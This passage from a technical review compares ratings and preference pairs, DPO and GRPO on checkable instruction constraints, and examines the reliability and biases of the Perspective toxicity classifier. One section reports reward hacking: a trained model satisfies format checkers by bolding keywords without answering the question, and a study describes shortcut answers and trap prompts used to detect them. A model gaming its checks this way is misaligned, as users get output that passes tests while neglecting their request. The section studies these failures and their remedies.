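The classic analysis is *When Is It Better to Compare Than to Score?* (Shah et al., 2014). Its experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, found that comparisons were usually faster and less noisy than numerical scores. But each comparison carries less information, so comparing gives a more accurate estimate only if it is sufficiently less noisy.

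Suppose a rater's impression of each answer contains normally distributed random error, and the rater can either report both impressions as numbers or say which is higher. When the two answers are nearly equal in quality, the choice carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the gap that the two numbers carry, so it takes about 157 choices to match 100 pairs of ratings. Comparisons therefore give more information per hour if they reduce the typical error by more than about 20%, or if raters can make more than 1.57 choices in the time it takes to rate both answers once.

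The advantage of ratings over choices grows as the answers get further apart. If the true gap is twice the typical error in the difference between the ratings, nearly every rater picks the same answer, so a choice carries only 13% as much information as the ratings.

Real raters use scales inconsistently, as OpenAI found in its 2019 work. Asking them to compare two outputs instead avoids most of this error, and that benefit can easily outweigh the information lost.

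*HelpSteer2-Preference*, which Wang and colleagues at Nvidia released in 2024, allows a more direct test with language models. An earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, already had ratings from 0 to 4 for pairs of answers to the same prompt. The researchers collected preferences for the same pairs, with the strength of each preference on a scale from 1 to 3. They could then compare a reward model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings with one trained on the preferences, without differences in prompts or answers affecting the result.

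There are several ways to use the strength of a preference, written k here, with d for the difference between the two rewards:

> −log σ( d − k ) or −k · log σ( d )

The loss on the left requires a larger lead for a stronger preference, much as ODPO did with human rating gaps in summarisation. The loss on the right is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with strong preferences given up to three times the weight. Weighting the loss worked better in these experiments.

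RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model trained on helpfulness ratings reached 93.0% and the best model trained only on comparisons reached 92.7%, a difference too small to matter on a test with about 3,000 pairs. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted comparisons, with a final adjustment to the model's weights, raised the result to 94.1%. Ratings and comparisons therefore seem to contain partly different information, although the additional training and the final adjustment may also have contributed to the gain.

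Ratings also help when the attribute and the overall preference conflict. HelpSteer2's annotators rated verbosity and complexity separately from helpfulness, so a developer can choose how much to penalize long or complex answers without first estimating how much those properties influenced an overall choice.

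## Instructions that a program can check

Sometimes the user specifies the attribute in the prompt, for example by asking for at most 100 words, a list of exactly three items, or an answer that includes a certain phrase. A short program can check such rules with almost no error, so most of the doubts about classifiers and learned reward models don't apply. The target also changes with every prompt, so a model can't satisfy every rule by adopting one style, the way it can lower its toxicity by always writing blandly.

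### Constraints and their checkers

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and GRPO on instructions that a program can check. Each prompt combines an ordinary request, such as a summary or a recipe, with one or more *constraints* on the output. The constraints come from templates with blanks that the researchers fill in, such as the maximum number of sentences. A Python function for each template reads the finished answer and returns pass or fail.

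The usual test is IFEval, which has 541 prompts built from 25 templates for lengths, required or forbidden words, letter case and formats. When *DIAL* (2026), a study of adjustable instruction following, left the constraints out of the prompts, models satisfied them by chance only about 10% of the time. With the constraints included, many models scored above 80% by 2025. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had trained heavily on the same 25 templates, so they wrote a second test, IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, including some odd ones such as ending every sentence with an emoji or using only words whose lengths are prime numbers. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

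These tests are scored in several ways. Prompt-level accuracy requires an answer to satisfy every constraint in its prompt, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. Strict checking uses the answer as written. Loose checking, as *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes it, also tries versions without the first line, the last line or the emphasis markers, and accepts the answer if any version passes. An answer that would meet a format rule except for an opening line such as "Here is your summary" can therefore pass.

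### DPO and GRPO with the same checkers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained two versions of Tülu-3-8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One had only been trained to imitate example answers (supervised training), while the other had also gone through DPO on general preference pairs afterward. Each prompt contained up to five constraints.

To make the DPO data, the researchers collected answers from five other models, including Tülu-3-70B and Llama 3.1 405B. They built pairs for 31,751 prompts, each with a preferred answer that satisfied every constraint and a rejected answer that failed at least one. GRPO used the same prompts and checkers, but the model being trained wrote its own answers, 16 per prompt in the researchers' standard set-up.

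| Starting model | Test | Before | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| After supervised training | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After supervised training and DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| After supervised training and DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO in all four comparisons. Its lead on IFEval was 9 to 10 points, roughly four standard errors if each of the 541 prompts counts once. On IFBench, it led by 3.4 points when training started from the supervised model and by 1.3 points when it started from the DPO-trained one. The 1.3-point lead is about four prompts out of 300, so it could easily be chance. A second round of DPO seems to have lowered the IFEval score slightly, but the scores from before that round come from a different set of results and may not use exactly the same version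 of the metric.

Both methods finished higher when they started from the DPO-trained model, but starting from a model with more training didn't always lead to a higher score. In other runs, Pyatkin and colleagues applied GRPO to base models, which had learned only to predict text, and prompted them to reason before answering. The base Llama 3.1 reached 54.1% on IFBench and the base Qwen2.5 reached 53.7%, while the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 reached 45.9%. The base-model runs allowed much longer outputs and had no KL penalty, so the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the starting point.

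On unfamiliar constraints, the rest of the recipe mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Starting from the same DPO-trained model, the final GRPO run scored 92.2% on IFEval and 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench score was 14 points higher than GRPO's in the comparison with DPO. Training with five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two. The range of values in the templates also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one trained on a range that included both.

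The comparison between DPO and GRPO uses the same prompts, checkers and starting models, but the training answers and their scoring differ. DPO learned from a fixed set of other models' answers, while GRPO learned from the current model's own answers, which changed as the model improved. GRPO's reward also adds up the results for the individual constraints, so an answer that satisfies four out of five earns more than one that satisfies two, whereas DPO's labels treat both as failures.

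DPO's settings may also have hurt its results. Pyatkin and colleagues used a β of 5. With the standard loss, a pair's weight would then fall to 0.02 once the two log-ratios differed by only 0.8, which would keep the model very close to its starting point. This effect would be much weaker if their code averaged log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. They report a single setting, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

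### One GRPO step with pass/fail rewards

With a single constraint, the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing answer gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two passing answers and lowers it for every token in the other six.

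More generally, if a share p of the answers pass, the advantages are

> pass: +√( (1 − p) / p )  fail: −√( p / (1 − p) )

Rare results therefore get the largest advantages. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If seven pass, the single failure gets −2.65.

If all eight answers fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about the constraint from that prompt. Groups in which every answer fails are common with difficult prompts. When Pyatkin and colleagues checked answers for their DPO pairs, Llama 3 8B satisfied every constraint only 6% of the time. A model that passed 6% of the time on each prompt would produce no passing answer in 61% of groups of eight, or 37% of groups of 16.

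Preference pairs have the same problem, because each pair needs at least one answer that passes. Even Qwen-72B, the most successful of the five models, satisfied all the constraints in only 26% of its answers. More than half of the fully correct answers were to prompts with one constraint, and only 2% were to prompts with five. Using several models helped less than it might have, because they mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts.

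### The pairs inside GRPO

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that GRPO with pass/fail rewards is a weighted *contrastive loss*, meaning a loss that raises the probability of one set of examples relative to another. In the example above, the two passes contribute 2/8 × 1.73 and the six failures contribute 6/8 × 0.58. Both products equal 0.433, so the passing and failing answers pull equally hard in opposite directions. Apart from the KL penalty, and as long as the clip isn't active, the objective for one prompt is

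> σ · ( average ratio of passing answers − average ratio of failing answers ), where σ = √( p(1 − p) )

The ratio is the new-to-old probability ratio that PPO clips, computed here over a whole answer. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) rewrites this expression as a sum over all pass–fail pairs in the group. Two passes and six failures make 12 pairs, each with a weight of 0.433/12, or about 0.036.

As in the earlier programming experiments, preference pairs preserve most of the information in a pass/fail reward, because every pass–fail pair has the same score gap. When GRPO samples two answers and only one passes, their advantages are +1 and −1, so it is training on a single pair from the current model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study, "It Takes Two", in which GRPO with two answers per prompt matched or exceeded GRPO with 16 on most reasoning tests.

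GRPO and DPO still weight pairs differently. DPO's weight depends on how far the model has already shifted the two answers' relative probability from the reference model's, while GRPO's depends on the other answers in the group. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses an example with graded rewards to prove that the two methods aren't equivalent. If a group contains only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their advantages differ by 2.0. Adding two answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces that difference to about 0.9, even though the original two rewards haven't changed.

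The division by σ also changes what GRPO aims for. Mroueh analyses GRPO as a series of rounds, each of which finds the exact best model for the advantages calculated from the previous round. The odds of passing after a round are

> odds under the reference model × exp( 1 / (βσ) )

For the standard objective with the same pass/fail reward, the factor would be exp(1/β). If the reference model passes 25% of the time and β is 1, the best model under the standard objective would pass about 48% of the time. Under GRPO, the rate would rise to 77% after one round and then approach 81%. The same β allows more drift under GRPO than under PPO because σ is never more than one half.

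Mroueh proves that if the reference model sometimes passes and the success rate settles, it settles above the reference model's rate. If the reference model never passes, the rate stays at zero. The proof leaves out GRPO's clipping, but an experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics gave similar results. The model's average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, but hardly changed on questions it had never answered correctly.

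### Pairs or stale samples?

If GRPO with pass/fail rewards is so close to learning from pairs, the use of pairs probably doesn't explain DPO's 9-to-10-point deficit on IFEval. The source of the answers is a more likely cause, and *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* tested it directly by changing how often DPO refreshed its samples.

The researchers at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the same loss in each DPO run but varied s, the number of training steps between updates of the model that writes the answers. Offline DPO never updated that model, so all the answers came from the starting model. Online DPO updated it after every step, and *semi-online* DPO updated it every 5, 10 or 100 steps.

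For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known solution. For DPO, each problem supplied one pair, made up of a correct and an incorrect answer drawn at random. Problems without both were left out. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
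| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained about half as much as online DPO. Preference pairs worked as well as scalar rewards once the answers were reasonably fresh, and refreshing the answers every 100 steps was enough. The differences among the last four rows are mostly within the noise, especially on AMC23, where the standard errors are 4 to 6 points.

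The other task was ordinary chat, which no program can check, so a learned reward model scored the answers. GRPO used these scores as rewards, while DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Two versions of GPT-4 served as judges on both tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval with a correction for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
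|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO was again far behind. Online DPO beat GRPO on three of the four measures and lost on the fourth, even though its labels showed only which answer the reward model scored higher, not by how much. Some of offline DPO's deficit may come from repetition. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and a full pass took 32 steps, so a run of 1,500 steps would go over the same fixed pairs about 47 times. Online runs repeated the prompts but generated new answers each time.

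The researchers also checked whether using only two answers per problem hurt DPO's results. They averaged its loss over every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, which brings it close to the pairwise form of GRPO. The results hardly changed. Adding GRPO's loss to this version made no clear difference either.

Online DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly. On mathematics, the answers could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed frozen while the trained model moved away from it. The researchers reduced these failures by adjusting the optimiser and updating the reference model together with the model that writes the answers. On chat, training with a refresh every 100 steps was too unstable to use.

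These results make stale samples the most likely explanation for much of the gap on IFEval. Other models wrote Pyatkin and colleagues' DPO data, so it was less like the trained model's own output than Meta's offline data was. A pair from Qwen-72B and Yi-34B may differ in many ways unrelated to the constraint, and some preferred answers may be text that an 8-billion-parameter model would seldom write. GRPO's credit for partial success remains a possible second cause, because the results don't include a run of online DPO with the IFEval checkers on the model's own answers.

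### From mathematics to attributes

A program can mark a whole math answer as pass or fail, as it can with a format rule, but math is harder for a model to get right. A model may lack the ability to solve a problem, and as it improves, it makes new kinds of mistakes that old samples don't contain. Most models can already write a sentence without an insult or stop after 100 words, and they mainly need to do so more reliably.

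The benefit of fresh samples should therefore carry over best to demanding prompts, such as those with five constraints, where the starting model rarely succeeds. The chat results suggest that the benefit isn't limited to pass/fail rewards. It isn't specific to these two tasks either, since fresh responses also helped DPO greatly in the earlier safety experiments with Llama 2.

Meta's result should carry over less well to attributes that the starting model already gets right much of the time. This is consistent with DPO's success on film reviews, where it trained on a fixed set of the model's own completions. Toxicity is an intermediate case because the model produces plenty of harmless continuations overall but few for some prompts. Meta's comparison also used only one 8-billion-parameter model. It reports benchmark scores but no reward–KL frontier, so it can't show which method gets more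 reward at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

### Several constraints at once

When a prompt has several constraints, the reward can be all-or-nothing or proportional to the share of constraints satisfied. With an all-or-nothing reward, most groups of responses to difficult prompts provide no training signal. A proportional reward provides a signal more often, but GRPO's normalisation can distort that signal.

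*MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three problems with groups whose rewards vary little. First, one small slip can bring a severe penalty. If a prompt has five constraints and seven of eight answers satisfy all of them while the eighth misses one, the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, but the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65. Second, the advantages don't reflect how well the group did overall. They would be exactly the same if seven answers satisfied one constraint and the eighth satisfied none. Third, if all eight answers satisfy the same number of constraints, every advantage is zero.

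MDP-GRPO changes several parts of the procedure:

- It samples the answers in a group at different temperatures, some cautious and some more random, so that their rewards are more likely to differ.
- It adds an absolute measure of success to the group-relative advantage. With C constraints and a reward r equal to the share satisfied, this measure is 2√C · (r − 0.5). For five constraints it runs from −2.24 to +2.24, and it stays informative about the level of success even if all the answers tie.
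- It passes both measures through a function that caps their size and penalises poor answers more than it rewards good ones. It can also apply a stronger KL penalty to answers with negative advantages.

When every answer in a group fails, the absolute measure lowers the probability of those answers but doesn't indicate what to write instead.

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained two small models on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. The figures are for training with eight answers per group and give the percentage of test prompts for which the model satisfied every constraint. The FollowBench test uses both rules and language-model judges.

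| Model and test | Before | GRPO | MDP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, IFEval | 45.1 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, the researchers' own test | 18.8 | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, FollowBench | 52.9 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 46.8 | 58.5 | 59.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers' own test | 20.8 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, FollowBench | 59.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the gain on IFEval. The additions improved every figure and also helped in all six comparisons with four answers per group, but most of the improvements are small enough to be noise in tests of around 500 prompts. The full combination was often no better than one or two of its parts. On IFEval with Gemma, for instance, the capped advantages alone reached 65.8%. Using different temperatures helped most with groups of four, where identical rewards are more common.

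Training can also use partial success by comparing answers. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, rank one answer above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. For example, a prompt might have a word limit, a required keyword and a format rule. One answer passes the word limit and the keyword, a second passes only the format rule, and a third passes only the word limit. The first ranks above the third. The second can't be ranked against either, because nobody has said how much the format rule is worth compared with the other two checks.

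Their method, POLPO, samples answers from the current model and scores each one with DPO's implicit reward. It then raises the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. In this example, the second answer doesn't affect the loss, which equals DPO's loss on the first and third.

A small programming task showed how much the choice of comparisons can matter. A simple model, not a language model, had to fill in three branches of a FizzBuzz program, which replaces multiples of two chosen numbers with words. Sixty inputs served as separate checks, and the experiment used three pairs of numbers with five runs per pair.

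| Training signal | Runs reaching a 90% chance of a perfect program |
|---|---|
| POLPO | All 15, after about 100,000 samples |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 7 of 15, within 512,000 samples |
| GRPO, perfect programs only | None |
| POLPO's loss, perfect programs only | None |

The last row uses the same pairwise loss as the first but compares only perfect programs with imperfect ones. It failed just as GRPO did with the corresponding reward. The benefit came from the information about partial improvement, and the pairwise loss couldn't make up for its absence.

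GRPO still got stuck in most runs even when the reward was the share of checks passed. With the numbers 3 and 11, its programs passed 98% of the checks on average midway through training, but they had only a 0.03% chance of correctly handling the input 33, a multiple of both. A program that always fails the same rare check can still have a high average score. Yamashita and colleagues also report that their method succeeds completely more often than GRPO on coding and instruction-following tasks with language models.

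### Satisfying the constraint and neglecting the request

Exact checkers measure the constraint without error, but they don't measure the rest of the answer. In an extreme case shown by Pyatkin and colleagues, a prompt contained a math question about pricing flowers and several constraints, including at least 972 words, a list of keywords and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never addressed the question.

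The broader results show a milder version of the same problem. Training with GRPO on the checkers raised the DPO-trained model's IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2%, but lowered its win rate on AlpacaEval, which consists mainly of ordinary requests, from 33.5% to 21.3%. Its scores fell less on MMLU, from 68.7% to 66.4%, and on a test of grade-school mathematics, from 84.3% to 83.2%, so the training hurt the quality of the answers much more than the model's knowledge.

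The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate the model's answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts without showing it the constraints, and the scores were lower after GRPO than before. Some of this decline comes from following the constraints. A summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will read badly to a judge that hasn't been shown that constraint. The decline on AlpacaEval is harder to excuse, since few of its requests would justify sacrificing the content.

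Their remedy adds a general reward model to the checkers. If an answer gets any reward from the checkers, the training code adds 1 when the reward model scores the answer above a threshold and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. If each constraint is worth 1 point, passing the threshold makes a difference of 1.5 points, so an answer that ignores the question can still get a higher reward than a helpful one by satisfying two more constraints.

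| Tülu-3-8B after DPO, then | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| GRPO on the checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| GRPO on the checkers and the reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combined reward preserved most of the model's AlpacaEval score. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight, but the model kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Its score comes from step 1,100, while the researchers typically trained for about 2,000 steps, so shorter training may partly explain both the preserved AlpacaEval score and the smaller gains.

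A stricter alternative is to give no reward unless the answer also does what the user wanted. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) use a language model to judge this separately from the constraints. In their example, a user asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and a model can pass the format check by returning the word "title" in those brackets. They wrote trap prompts that invite such shortcuts but did not use them to compute the reward, so that training couldn't teach the model to avoid detection. Adding the judge reduced the share of traps that produced a shortcut from 14.5% to 7.6%.

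With the judge and 3,625 prompts chosen for suitable difficulty, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's IFEval score from 79.5% to 87.4%, and the model's average on 12 general tests barely changed. But the judge is itself a language model that decides whether an answer fulfils the request, and training can exploit its mistakes as well as the checkers'.

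## How far the toxicity score can be trusted

Toxicity is harder to measure reliably than length because a classifier can misjudge it. Many of the toxicity results above depend on the Perspective API for the reward, the test or both. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. Its engineering lead, Lucy Vasserman, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and remove harmful training data.

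### What a Perspective score means

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make someone leave a discussion. The score estimates how likely a reader is to see a text that way. In an example from the tool's documentation, quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a score of 0.7 therefore indicates more certainty than 0.5, but not a worse insult. A crude joke that everyone recognises as rude can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

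The labels come from crowd-workers. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected labels for more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments, and Jigsaw lists ten annotations per comment from about 4,000 people for a dataset of this kind. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that each comment in a later collection of news comments had 3 to 10 raters. The share of raters who called a comment toxic could serve as the target for a classifier. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger training set of 38 million records, mostly in English. Human annotators labelled its texts, which came from comments that websites had sent to the service and allowed it to store.

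Researchers disagree about whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that 90% of texts scored 0.9 are toxic. Welbl and colleagues say they are, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, say they aren't, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Both could be right, since scores that are calibrated on balanced data can be far too high where toxic text is rarer. If 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, and the outputs otherwise resemble the balanced data, an output scored 0.9 has only a 16% chance of being toxic.

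Correcting the toxicity score for the true share of toxic text subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every output, so it doesn't change which of two outputs scores better. Preference pairs made with the scorer therefore stay the same, and a reward based on log-odds still leads to the same best model. The correction does change a reward based on the probability itself and any count of outputs that score above 0.5.

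### How researchers used the tool

Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier or compared it with others, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were critiques. The exact split is less certain than the total because one researcher assigned the categories, and when a language model repeated the task, its labels for type of use matched the researcher's in 80% of cases.

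Their main objection is that developers often used one tool for several of these jobs. Suppose a developer uses Perspective to filter the training data and then to test the model. If Perspective wrongly scores a dialect as toxic, the filter removes text in that dialect, the model seldom writes it, and the model's test score improves. The same happens when a developer uses one classifier to supply rewards or label preference pairs and then to test the model. Testing with a second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

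Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit the published documentation doesn't mention. This makes no difference to a continuation of 20 tokens, but an insult at the end of a long answer wouldn't have affected the score. Under the public definition, a toxic comment is both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the annotation instructions allowed the label for either reason alone.

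Hartmann and colleagues argue for publicly governed measurement tools and did not run new accuracy tests. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about the tool, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that its competitors are better.

### Updates that changed past results

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, often without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect by rescoring the texts in RealToxicityPrompts.

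| RealToxicityPrompts | Published in 2020 | Scored again in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a score above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences with a score of 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The newer version of the scorer rated 46% fewer of the same prompts as toxic. (The paper reports 49%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Many of the changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version also detected some unusually spelled swear words that the older one had missed.

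Toxicity scores from different versions of the classifier are not comparable, even if the newer version is better. Expected maximum toxicity for UDDIA, a detoxification method, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs months after publication. By comparison, Quark and PPO differed by 2.2 points on this measure in Lu, Welleck and colleagues' tests. A researcher who scored a new method with the current version and copied older methods' scores from earlier papers could therefore report a large improvement that came entirely from the update.

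The updates didn't lower every model's score equally, so they also changed rankings. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the value changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The updates hardly affected the least toxic models.

Comparisons within a single paper are safer if the researchers scored all the outputs at about the same time. Even then, they may have chosen the prompts using scores from an old version of the scorer. Hugging Face and Amini et al. both kept prompts with toxicity above 0.3, and the dataset's published scores date from 2020. Anyone can repeat that selection, but it probably includes many prompts that a later version would rate as harmless.

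### After 2026

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its stated reasons are that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a separate service of this kind has fallen.

Perspective's closure means that nobody will be able to check a published score against the service or test a new method with the same scorer as the old ones. Methods that used Perspective during training, such as Quark, will need a different reward, so rerunning them will not replicate the original experiment. The published comparisons remain evidence about the outputs tested and the classifier version used.

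Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, and released the scores with the date of each query. Researchers can compare future classifiers against this fixed set of scores, but it doesn't cover text that models have yet to write. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study that still relied on Perspective, stored every raw response from the service, so its authors can at least reanalyse their data.

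Publishing the models' outputs is even more useful, because other researchers can then use any classifier to score old and new methods together. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues recommended publishing both the outputs and the date they were scored.

Hartmann and colleagues consider several replacements for Perspective. Detoxify, which Yang and colleagues used to study DPO, has downloadable weights, so an update can't silently change its results. However, it was trained on Jigsaw's public comment datasets and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic regardless of tone. Detoxify and Perspective may agree partly because their training labels are similar. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but its model name always points to the latest version, so its scores could also change without notice.

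Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that check a text against a written policy. A developer can state exactly what counts as a violation, but studies that word the policy differently measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues therefore want anyone who uses a language model as a judge to publish the model's instructions and settings. In their view, no available classifier has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures.

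They don't compare how accurately these tools match human judgement, but they cite a 2025 test by Tonneau and colleagues on posts representing a day on Twitter. In that test, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still did better than academic classifiers. Llama 3.1 8B distinguished toxic from harmless ToxiGen sentences almost perfectly, but those sentences are machine-written, so the result is little evidence of how it would judge dialect or reclaimed slurs.

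### Errors that follow dialect and identity

Toxicity classifiers make systematic errors as well as random ones, and the systematic errors don't cancel out over thousands of outputs as the random ones mostly would. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave a score of 0.06 to "I saw him yesterday" and 0.95 to "I saw his ass yesterday", an equivalent phrase in African American English that speakers of the dialect understand as harmless.

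Sap and colleagues looked for the cause in two collections of tweets labelled by crowd-workers. In both, tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled offensive or abusive. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and measured how often it wrongly applied these labels.

| Training data | Label | Wrongly applied to African American English | Wrongly applied to white-aligned English |
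|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues' 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta and colleagues' 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These error rates are measured against the crowd-workers' labels, which are assumed to be correct. If the workers labelled some harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, the true rates would be higher.

A further experiment suggests that raters had overestimated how offensive tweets in African American English were. Sap and colleagues asked workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Without extra information, workers said yes in 42.5% of the judgements on tweets in African American English. The figure was 33.1% when the task pointed out the dialect, and 30.1% when it asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have answered more cautiously to avoid seeming prejudiced, so part of the fall may not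 be a correction. But raters labelled the same words differently depending on what they knew about the dialect or author, and a classifier that reads only the text can't take that information into account.

Identity terms and language can also distort the score. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a harmless comment from someone who described himself as a gay man scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. Absolute scores from different languages are therefore hard to compare. This is less of a problem for Li and colleagues' finding that training on English preference pairs reduced toxicity in 17 languages, because they compared scores before and after training within each language. Errors within a language could still distort those comparisons.

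### Low scores and their side effects

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested what happens when developers push Perspective's score very low, using three methods on a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The first removed web pages with high Perspective scores from the training data. The second generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated almost certainly harmless, or the best-rated of the four if none qualified. The third was PPLM, here used to steer the model away from toxic language. The table shows the toxicity probability, again with 25 continuations per prompt.

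| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on the training data | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on the outputs | 31% | 5% |
| PPLM and both filters | 8% | 1% |

At least three people judged each of 300 continuations from every model tested. Their average toxicity ratings fell roughly as Perspective's did, so the methods had reduced toxicity and not just lowered the classifier's scores. But after strong detoxification, people often disagreed with Perspective's high scores for individual texts.

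Part of this disagreement is expected when toxic text becomes rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's outputs are toxic, 96% of the flagged outputs are toxic. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, only 31% of the flagged outputs are toxic, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Most of the remaining score then comes from false alarms, and further training mainly teaches the model to avoid whatever triggers them.

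This helps to explain why the models that Welbl and colleagues detoxified became worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested other detoxified models on tweets. Perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended, but also somewhat on harmless tweets in white-aligned English. The study also tested the models on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities or used African American English, and Welbl and colleagues describe its results as consistent with their own.

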